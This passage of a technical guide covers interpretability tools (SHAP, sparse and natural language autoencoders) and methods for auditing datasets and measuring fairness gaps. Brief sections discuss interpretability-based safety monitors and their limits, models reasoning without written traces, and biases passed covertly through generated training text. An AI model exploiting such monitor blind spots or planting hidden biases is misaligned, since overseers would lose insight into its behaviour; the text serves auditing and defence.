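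Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. An auditor who receives a list of well-named features should ask how a frozen version of the autoencoder scored on the same tests.

### Using SHAP on internal features

Even a real feature may have no effect on a particular output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions could identify the features that do have an effect. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained simple classifiers of film reviews on these features and used SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to the classifications.

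To check the attributions, researchers strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant.

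The attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely than with the interventions. For the neural network, correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. An auditor who took the methods' agreement as confirmation that they were right would have been wrong about what the features did.

The researchers also edited 100 sentences in ways that should change the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, the attributions identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word, they scored 0.52. Explanation tools had the same difficulty with missing watermarks.

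Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the added classifiers, which were right only about three quarters of the time, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own choice of words. The linear classifier's raw weights predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41, so the information was partly available, but SHAP's averaged values lost it. The study covers one small model and one autoencoder, and the correlations could differ for others.

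### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder does away with separate features and names, and describes an activation directly in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

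$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the rebuilt one. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows whether a description identifies an internal state, not whether it explains what the state does. They imagine a description that lists the vocabulary that triggers the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the vocabulary alone. If so, the score might hardly change if someone deleted the stated purpose or replaced it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. This is the same difference between sufficiency and faithfulness, except that here a sufficient description is one that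 can be used to rebuild an activation instead of an output.

Some of the original researchers' results fit this argument. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped more than false claims on unrelated subjects, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right subject. The rate of invented details did not fall during training. The researchers removed no claims about the model's thinking, where errors are hardest to detect.

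The best evidence for the method comes from interventions. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the output, but they object to stronger readings that describe a state as a belief. For instance, a state described as the model's belief that it is being tested might only register that the prompt looks artificial.

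Their argument shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct, but it doesn't show how often the explanations are wrong. The developers advise users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld point out that such confirmation is hardest for hidden motives, where users would most like to rely on the descriptions.

The same gap affects tools that name sparse autoencoder features. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to name a feature from its direction alone. The best version's names agreed with existing names for 56% of features sampled from a whole autoencoder. The existing names also came from a language model, so agreement doesn't show that either name is right.

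### Whether the tools improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues tested these translations on the same task as the self-explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and judged whether a given edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

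None of the tools improved the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 over 1,294 predictions from the conversation alone, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with the oracle and 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

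The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions included the causal link for only three. This is close to what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to fill in the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc". The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. But Gemma had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value stopped it from choosing "xqc".

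The tools may still suggest causes that nobody has considered, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of odd behaviour and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. For every case, both models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

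These results concern behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. These tools have done better at finding hidden behaviour that researchers trained into a model, possibly because that training leaves unusual traces in the activations. The predictors were also not allowed to alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

Anthropic, which developed natural language autoencoders, uses tools of this kind with similar reservations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with results expected within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier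 Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

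## Finding underrepresentation, biased labels and proxies in a dataset

A faithful explanation can show that a model penalises applicants from District X, but not whether the records it learned from were fair. To find that out, an auditor has to inspect the data. The inspection starts with the easiest check and ends with the hardest:

1. Compare each group's share of the data with its share of the population the model will serve.
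2. Train a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, which shows how strong the proxies are.
3. Examine where the labels came from and whether they are wrong more often for one group.

The auditor needs to know each person's group, which can be a legal problem because the protected attribute is often sensitive personal data. Recital 70 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

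### Comparing group shares

Whether group B's 20% share of the loan records is too small depends on its share of future applicants. That figure has to come from outside the dataset. Past applications are an imperfect guide because people who expect to be refused may never apply.

The auditor should also count the examples in each combination of group and outcome. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 images, but only about 440 show a tumour on very dark skin. If 15% of the images go into the test data, the true-positive rate for that group depends on about 66 images.

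### Predicting the protected attribute

The AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other features measures how strong the proxies are. It is the probability that the model scores a random member of group B higher than a random member of group A, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate the groups no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

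In the loan data, 75% of group B (150 of 200) and 10% of group A (80 of 800) live in District X. Suppose the model uses only the district and gives residents of District X a higher score for belonging to group B. For a random pair, the chance that only the group B applicant lives there is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The chance that both or neither live there is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. So

$$\text{AUC}=0.675+\tfrac12\times 0.30=0.825$$

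Accuracy would be a less useful measure, because guessing that everyone belongs to group A is already right for 80% of applicants.

The model should use all the features together, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. The auditor should then check individual values, since an average over everyone can hide a rare value that reveals the group of a few people. If ten applicants come from one village and all belong to group B, a feature for that village has an AUC of only 0.525, yet it identifies those ten with certainty. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) found the same problem in Adult, a dataset of American census records. Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked coming from the United States above coming from China, India or Vietnam as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander race. The paper's own test, which checks each value separately, flagged the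 three Asian countries, as well as "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex.

A strong proxy may be worth keeping. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that features relevant to a decision may also reveal group membership. It also cites a study that used an unexpected proxy, friendships on Facebook, to predict users' sexual orientation. A high AUC for predicting group membership shows that a model could infer the group, but not that it does.

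### Why biased labels are the hardest to find

The lender approved 60 of the 200 applicants in group B. Suppose that 100 of the applicants deserved approval, including all 60 who were approved. The lender then wrongly refused 40 people. If instead only those 60 deserved approval, every decision was right. Both cases produce the same table, with 60 approvals, 140 refusals and identical features, so no calculation on the table alone can distinguish them.

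The lender could use a better label than its own decisions, such as whether the applicant repaid. But it only observes repayment for people it approved, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If 54 of the 60 approved applicants in group B repaid, the share of the whole group who would have repaid could be from 27% (54 of 200), if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 97% (194 of 200), if all of them would have.

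Comparing only the approved applicants doesn't solve this. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can approve people with similar repayment rates in each group even though the groups as a whole differ. However, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a test that can sometimes show that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

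### Which form of prejudice does the most damage

Ceccon and colleagues compared the three forms of bias by deliberately adding them to data. They used seven datasets, one of them with two different protected attributes, for a total of eight settings. They altered only the training and validation data, then tested each model on a sample without the added bias. They removed the protected attribute from the features and repeated each experiment ten times.

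The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the true-positive rates of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. "Flipped" means the researchers changed favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. The models are logistic regressions for tabular data and neural networks for images.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Proxy AUC | No added bias | Group left out of training | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
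|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German Credit (loans), age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
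| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Leaving a whole group out of training changed the gap by 7 points or less in every setting except sex in the Adult data, and it narrowed the gap in four settings. Flipping all the favourable labels widened the gap by 18 to 47 points in six of the eight settings.

The two exceptions, COMPAS and Folktables, have the weakest proxies. A model that can't tell the groups apart can't learn to treat only one of them badly, so the biased labels affect both. When all the labels in COMPAS were flipped, the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly fell from 85% to 22% for White defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The resulting 15-point gap looks harmless only because the model had become nearly useless for both groups.

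A comparison across eight settings can't prove that proxies are the reason, but when the researchers removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one at a time, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap, which supports their interpretation. If it is right, the invented loan data would be at high risk if 40% of the deserved approvals are mislabeled, because the district alone is already a fairly strong proxy.

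Ceccon and colleagues also report that once 20% of the labels were wrong, leaving the group out was often better than including it. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight settings, but in most of them the difference was within the variation between runs. This result is a reason to check labels before collecting more data from a group, and the researchers warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers with few good examples from a group use them for testing first.

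The unaltered test labels may already contain errors. COMPAS, for instance, relies on crime data of the kind described earlier. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of the added bias.

### The Data Bias Profile

An auditor usually has only the suspect dataset and no clean sample for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues designed the Data Bias Profile for this situation. It combines three measures, one for each form of prejudice:

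- **Representation difference (RD):** the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. For the loan data it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- **Separation difference (SD):** how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable labels for the advantaged group.
- **Proxy strength (sAUC):** the AUC of a model that predicts the protected attribute, as in the district example.

To calculate SD, the auditor trains a model on the labels and compares AUCs in two ways:

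$$\text{SD}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\text{AUC}_{A^+B^-}-\text{AUC}_{B^+A^-}\bigr)+\bigl(\text{AUC}_{A}-\text{AUC}_{B}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term, $\text{AUC}_{A^+B^-}$, is the probability that an approved applicant from group A gets a higher score than a refused one from group B, and the second reverses the groups. The last two are the ordinary AUCs within each group. If the four values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.75, SD is (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15.

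In tests with added bias, each measure rose with its own form of prejudice and stayed fairly flat with the others. The main exception was SD on COMPAS, which barely moved as the researchers flipped more labels. Each measure also depends on an assumption that the auditor has to check separately:

| Measure | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| RD | The auditor knows each group's share of the population served | A value of 0.6 is correct if group B really makes up 20% of applicants |
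| SD | Biased labels are harder to predict | Consistent discrimination is easy to predict, and real differences between groups can also raise SD |
| sAUC | The records of group membership are accurate, and the model is good enough to find the proxies | A weak model can miss a combination of features, and an average can hide rare values |

The assumption behind SD is the least secure. Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels without regard to the other features, which makes the labels noisy, but real discrimination may follow a rule. Suppose the lender approves people in group A who earn over £20,000 and people in group B who earn over £30,000. A model that can infer the group from proxies will predict every label correctly, so all four AUCs are 1 and SD is 0. Conversely, if group A is better off on average, its approved applicants will easily outscore the refused ones in group B, and SD can be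 high even if every label is correct. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

The profile has no thresholds for acceptable values, so it is more useful for comparing datasets than for passing or failing one. In the researchers' example, the Adult data (by marital status) had high SD and strong proxies, while both were low in Folktables. Removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced the gaps in Adult but made almost no difference in Folktables, as expected from the profiles. Two datasets are too few to establish how well the profile predicts such results.

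### Searching for individual wrong labels

Another approach is to look for the particular examples with wrong labels. An influence function estimates how a model's error on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence}(j,k)\approx-\nabla L(x_k)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the training example, $x_k$ the test example, $L$ the model's error, $\nabla L$ the rate at which that error changes with each of the model's internal numbers, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive score means that the training example increases the model's error on the test example. If a training example does this for many misclassified test examples, the training example's label may be wrong.

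Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on handwritten fours and nines from the MNIST collection. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours and averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. That is roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms, few enough to check by hand.

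The evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Mislabelled images again scored higher on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, ten random images would include three or more mislabelled ones about 7% of the time, so this example adds little evidence. The network was also too large for the full calculation, so the researchers used only its last layer.

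All the errors were artificial, and the researchers added them only to the training data. In a real audit, the test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. If the lender's test records contain the same kind of wrongful refusals, a wrongful refusal in the training data helps the model predict them. It then gets a helpful influence score, and the auditor misses it.

Confident learning, another common method, has a similar weakness. It trains a model and flags an example when the model's probability for a different label exceeds that label's threshold. *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) warns that it is easy to construct cases where this strategy is unsound. For instance, if the lender refused nearly everyone in group B within a certain range of incomes, the model will confidently predict refusal for them, and the method won't flag those refusals.

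*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) improves the method by treating the groups separately. In simulated data where 70% of people belonged to the majority, a single model for both groups tended to repeat the bias in the labels. Separate models found more of the wrong labels and mistakenly flagged fewer correct ones. They still can't find errors that follow a consistent rule within a group.

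Wrong labels also affect fairness measurements. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) added the same level of label error to each group and found that calibration error changed about 1.5 times as much, in percentage terms, for the minority group.

### Outside evidence about the labels

A consistent bias can't be detected from the table alone, so the auditor needs other evidence. New assessors can review a sample of past cases without seeing the applicant's group or the original decision. If they would have approved 14 of 50 refused applicants from group B, that suggests about 39 wrongful refusals among the group's 140, though with a wide margin of error. The assessors should also review refusals from group A, because the lender may have been too strict with everyone. The review still relies on the applicants' files, which may contain proxies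 for group.

The lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. This costs money but directly provides the missing outcomes. A cheaper source is credit records for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, although people who got another loan may not be typical of everyone refused.

Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible labels with help from someone who knows the field. In medicine, a recorded diagnosis depends on access to a doctor, so a group with poor access can look healthier than it is. A test result from a programme that screens everyone would be less affected by unequal access.

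### Association tests for text

Text has no column of approvals and refusals, so auditors look for associations between groups and other words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. As *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes, it compares two sets of target words, such as male words $X$ and female words $Y$, with two sets of attribute words, such as career words $A$ and family words $B$:

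$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means that male words are closer to career words than female words are.

Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a tiny association can look very large. With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two words' scores, so $d$ is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the test can also report bias where there is none, partly because it is affected by how common each word is. The paper also shows that the same word can appear either more male or more female than another, depending on which attribute words the tester chooses.

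The auditor has to train embeddings on a collection of text before applying the test to it. According to *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), this makes the method less suitable for small collections, and a different training algorithm may give a different result. The scores also don't predict harm well. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable relationship between bias measured in embeddings and bias in the applications that use them. A high score is a reason to read the passages where the tested words occur, but it doesn't establish that the collection is prejudiced.

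### Audits of image collections

Auditing a collection of web images is difficult because nobody has recorded who appears in them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the people in almost all of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They had three AI models label samples of the images, kept the labels the models agreed on, and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers then labelled about 200 million people by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity.

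About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women. About 28% appeared to be White, four times as many as the next largest group, but the classifier found no clear indication of race for more than half. The researchers also counted who appeared in images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared in these images 57% more often, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as White and people perceived as East Asian each appeared 22% less often. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't show how the captions portray each person.

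Perceived race is also hard to label. On a sample of 648 images, two human annotators agreed with each other slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The classifier is therefore about as consistent as a human annotator, but neither's labels are based on how the people in the images identify themselves.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the associations carried over into models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in matching images. A straight-line formula based on these shares predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in two kinds of models, CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The results for race were inconclusive because there were too few images of people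 who weren't White. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on a related collection rather than LAION-400M itself. One of the AI models that labelled the training images also judged the gender of people in the generated images, so shared errors may have made the link between the two look stronger than it is.

An auditor can use such counts to see which categories are most likely to be biased, but not to calculate exactly how a model will behave. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants an image generator's output to match the real share of women in each profession. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and no known training method produces the desired result.

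### Classifiers that tell datasets apart

Researchers have also measured bias by training a classifier to recognise which collection an image came from. If two collections were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than guessing. Modern classifiers do far better, which some researchers took as evidence that the collections differ in content.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) shows that much of this success comes from image resolution. The researchers' classifiers identified which of three web collections an image came from 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections' images differ in original size, and shrinking them to a standard size leaves faint traces. When the researchers gave the classifiers meaningless textures at a size common in one collection, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to that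 collection. New classifiers trained only on the traces left by resizing reached 88% to 89% accuracy, better than those trained on the images themselves.

The researchers propose instead grouping the images by content, without giving the software each image's source. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. The remaining differences were real, since one collection had more people and indoor scenes, another more products and logos, and the third more landscapes and streets.

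The 47% probably understates the differences in content, because grouping finds only the main patterns in the images. The method also depends on another model to represent content, and equally good models may not exist for fields such as medical imaging. Neither approach measures prejudice directly. Two collections can differ in ways that affect no group, or be indistinguishable because both contain the same stereotypes.

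### Bias that no reader would notice

Reading a dataset carefully may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. When a language model with a particular bias writes training text for another model, the second model can acquire the bias even after someone has removed every explicit reference to it. None of the filters that earlier researchers tried could reliably detect or remove such a bias, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

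Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found that averaging over many texts can still reveal the topic of the bias. They convert each answer in the dataset into an embedding, subtract the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and average the differences. They then find the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that are closest to this average. For text with a hidden bias towards Catholicism, the nearest words included "spirituality" and "religion".

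When the researchers had an unbiased version of the model that wrote the text, the closest terms included a related one in 97% of cases, with false matches in 7%. When they didn't know which model had written it, the figures were 57% and 11%. Both pairs of figures are the best results from eight variants of the method, so they may somewhat overstate how well it works.

The method usually identifies a broad topic rather than the exact target, and it can't show whether the text favours or opposes it. The researchers tested it only on datasets where a single bias affected all the text, so an auditor who suspects a small amount of biased text in a larger collection can't yet rely on the method.

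### What dataset documentation adds

Documentation can supply facts that nobody can calculate from the data, such as who assigned the labels, what instructions they had, and which people the collection left out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists several formats, including Datasheets for Datasets, Dataset Nutrition Labels and Data Statements, but notes that no standard method exists. Most formats rely on written descriptions. Ceccon and colleagues suggest adding their profile, which would give readers figures to compare.

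According to *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), the AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to include information about the data, and Article 10(3) requires their datasets to be as free of errors as possible. A lender could meet that standard in a narrow sense by copying every past decision into its dataset correctly, even if the decisions were unfair. Its documentation should therefore explain that the labels are underwriters' decisions, how much discretion the underwriters had, and that nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

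## Measuring differences between groups when data are scarce or incomplete

Even when the labels are sound, a measured gap between groups is an estimate. The lender's 1,000 past decisions contain a gap of exactly 20 percentage points, but another 1,000 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general therefore needs a margin of error. She may also lack some of the records, the labels or the protected attribute.

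### The margin of error

For approval rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ in groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the statistical parity difference is

$$(p_A-p_B)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

With large groups, intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. For the loan records, the result is

$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{800}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx0.20\pm0.07$$

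The true gap is therefore probably between 13 and 27 points, and chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

Suppose the auditor looks at a subgroup of 20 people in group B, of whom the lender approved 6. The approval rate is still 30% and the gap with group A 20 points, but the interval now runs from about 0 to 40 points and just includes zero. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small size of the subgroup, so adding applicants from group A would hardly help. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people in the subgroup.

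The equalized odds difference needs even more data, because each true-positive rate depends only on people with a favourable label, and group B has just 60 of them. If a model gave favourable predictions to 80% of such people in both groups, the measured gap in true-positive rates would be zero, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat two racial groups equally on average, and men and women equally on average, while treating some combinations badly. In this invented example, a model makes decisions about 400 people:

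| | Men approved | Women approved | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| Group B | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| Overall rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by group and by sex can each show no gap even when women in group A and men in group B are approved at less than half the rate of everyone else. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

Checking every combination of attributes quickly leaves few people in each group. The COMPAS records use six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which make 36 combinations. If 1,000 loan applicants were spread evenly over 36 combinations, each would contain about 28 people. Real populations are uneven, so some would contain only two or three.

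One response is to multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population and set a limit on the result. This keeps tiny groups from being flagged, but it also hides serious harm to them. When each group is compared with all other applicants, group B's gap of 20 points becomes 0.04 after weighting by its 20% share, while the 20-person subgroup's gap of about 16 points becomes 0.003.

### Tests that adapt to group size

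Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace fixed limits with a statistical test that changes with the amount of data. The steps are:

1. Count the favourable and unfavourable decisions in the subgroup and among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the interval with the formula above.
3. If any count is lower, add 1 to each of the four counts and use the results to draw many plausible pairs of approval rates. The middle 95% of the gaps between them is the interval.
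4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

The second method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is an assumption about which rates are plausible, and updates it with the data. Adding 1 to each count corresponds to a prior that favours no particular rates. An auditor with relevant past results can use a different prior but must justify it.

The first method works for group B as a whole because its smallest count is 60, but the subgroup of 20 needs the second. The interval for the difference between this subgroup and group A runs from about −2 to 36 points, so the test does not detect a violation.

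Ferrara and colleagues tried the procedure on models trained on COMPAS and on the Adult census records. They split each dataset into training and test data in 20 ways and compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the 20 splits, but the test never found a violation. For a large group in Adult, the gap was below 10 points, but the test showed that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. No single limit on the size-weighted gap reproduced the test's results either.

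These results show that the test is more stable, but not that it is more often right. Nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets, and a test that never reported violations in small groups would also be perfectly stable.

The researchers also calculated the minimum evidence needed to reveal a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it would have to refuse at least 9 people in a subgroup of 10. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, it would have to refuse everyone in a subgroup of at least 35. With equal treatment, 35 people would all be refused about 2.5% of the time ($0.9^{35}$), and a smaller group would be more likely to have the same result by chance. Auditors can use such figures before collecting data to find out which subgroups they'll be able to assess.

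A small group may be treated unfairly even when the test detects no violation. Conversely, with 100,000 people in each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant but may have little practical importance. The auditor should therefore publish the interval as well as the test result.

### False alarms from many comparisons

A 5% significance level allows a false alarm in one of every 20 tests on groups that receive equal treatment. An auditor who tests 36 such combinations should expect about two false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

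$$1-0.95^{36}\approx 84\%$$

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes each interval about 63% wider and real discrimination harder to detect. The auditor can keep more ability to detect it by choosing a few combinations in advance, perhaps from complaints or past cases, and treating results for any others as tentative until checked on new data.

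Reporting only the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a lender approves 46% of applicants regardless of group, and each of 36 groups contains 28 people. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 40 percentage points between the highest and lowest approval rates. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) cites research showing that ordinary estimates of such summary measures are biased, and a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data to calculate limits on all the groups' gaps together.

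### How restricted data affects an audit

Outside auditors often receive only what a company is willing to share. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much different restrictions matter. They trained models to predict reoffending from the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and public health insurance coverage from the records of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York. They measured the racial gap with the complete audit data and calculated a 95% interval for it. They then reduced the quality of the data and recorded how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval.

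Cutting the sample by 70% left 68% of estimates inside the baseline interval on average, roughly as the formula above predicts. With 30% of the people, the margin of error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 1.8, so an interval that used to contain 95% of estimates would contain about 72%. An estimate outside the baseline interval isn't necessarily misleading, since it may still show a gap of similar size in the same direction.

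Reversals, in which a sample shows the wrong group at a disadvantage, are more serious. With a true gap of 7 points, they occurred in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Sampling error alone should cause a reversal in about 1% of samples of 1,000. The rest probably come from the study's design, since the researchers retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data and resampled each audit set 500 times. Their conclusion that samples below 1,000 are risky is still reasonable, particularly when one group is much smaller than the other.

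More data doesn't correct errors that affect one group more than another. The researchers deleted values of the five most important features only for the disadvantaged group. With just 1% of those values missing, 72% of estimates stayed within the baseline interval when the auditor could obtain the model's outputs, and 25% did when she had to build a replica of the model. When the auditor had the outputs, the missing values made small gaps look larger and large gaps look smaller. Omitting entire features also tended to hide large gaps. The estimates became unreliable once five to seven minor features were missing from the parole data, but only two or three from the insurance data.

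A company can protect people's privacy by publishing counts with random noise added, a technique called differential privacy. Lowering the privacy budget, written $\varepsilon$, adds more noise and strengthens the protection. Zaccour and colleagues found that a budget of about 0.5 was enough for reliable conclusions with 1,000 people, while a budget of 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

In the loan records, noise at a budget of 0.5 would typically shift group B's approval rate by about 1 point. At a budget of 0.05, it would shift the rate by about 11 points, three times the standard error from sampling. The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many people a count covers, so it distorts the rates of small groups more. For the subgroup of 20, even a budget of 0.5 would cause a typical error of 11 points.

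Synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones, did much worse. Records from one program, PrivBayes, appeared to show equal treatment whatever the true gap was, and those from three others understated it. An auditor who receives only synthetic records should not treat a small gap as evidence of fairness.

### Adding cases without labels

In medicine, the bottleneck is often the labels, because a clinician has to read each file. Semi-supervised auditing combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. Gao and Gronsbell's version, called Infairness, estimates a gap in true-positive rates as follows:

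1. Run the model on all the cases.
2. Within each group, use the labelled cases to fit a formula that predicts the label from the model's score and other information, such as age or insurance type.
3. Use this formula to estimate the probability $\hat m_i$ that each unlabelled case is positive.
4. Calculate each group's true-positive rate from the unlabelled cases:

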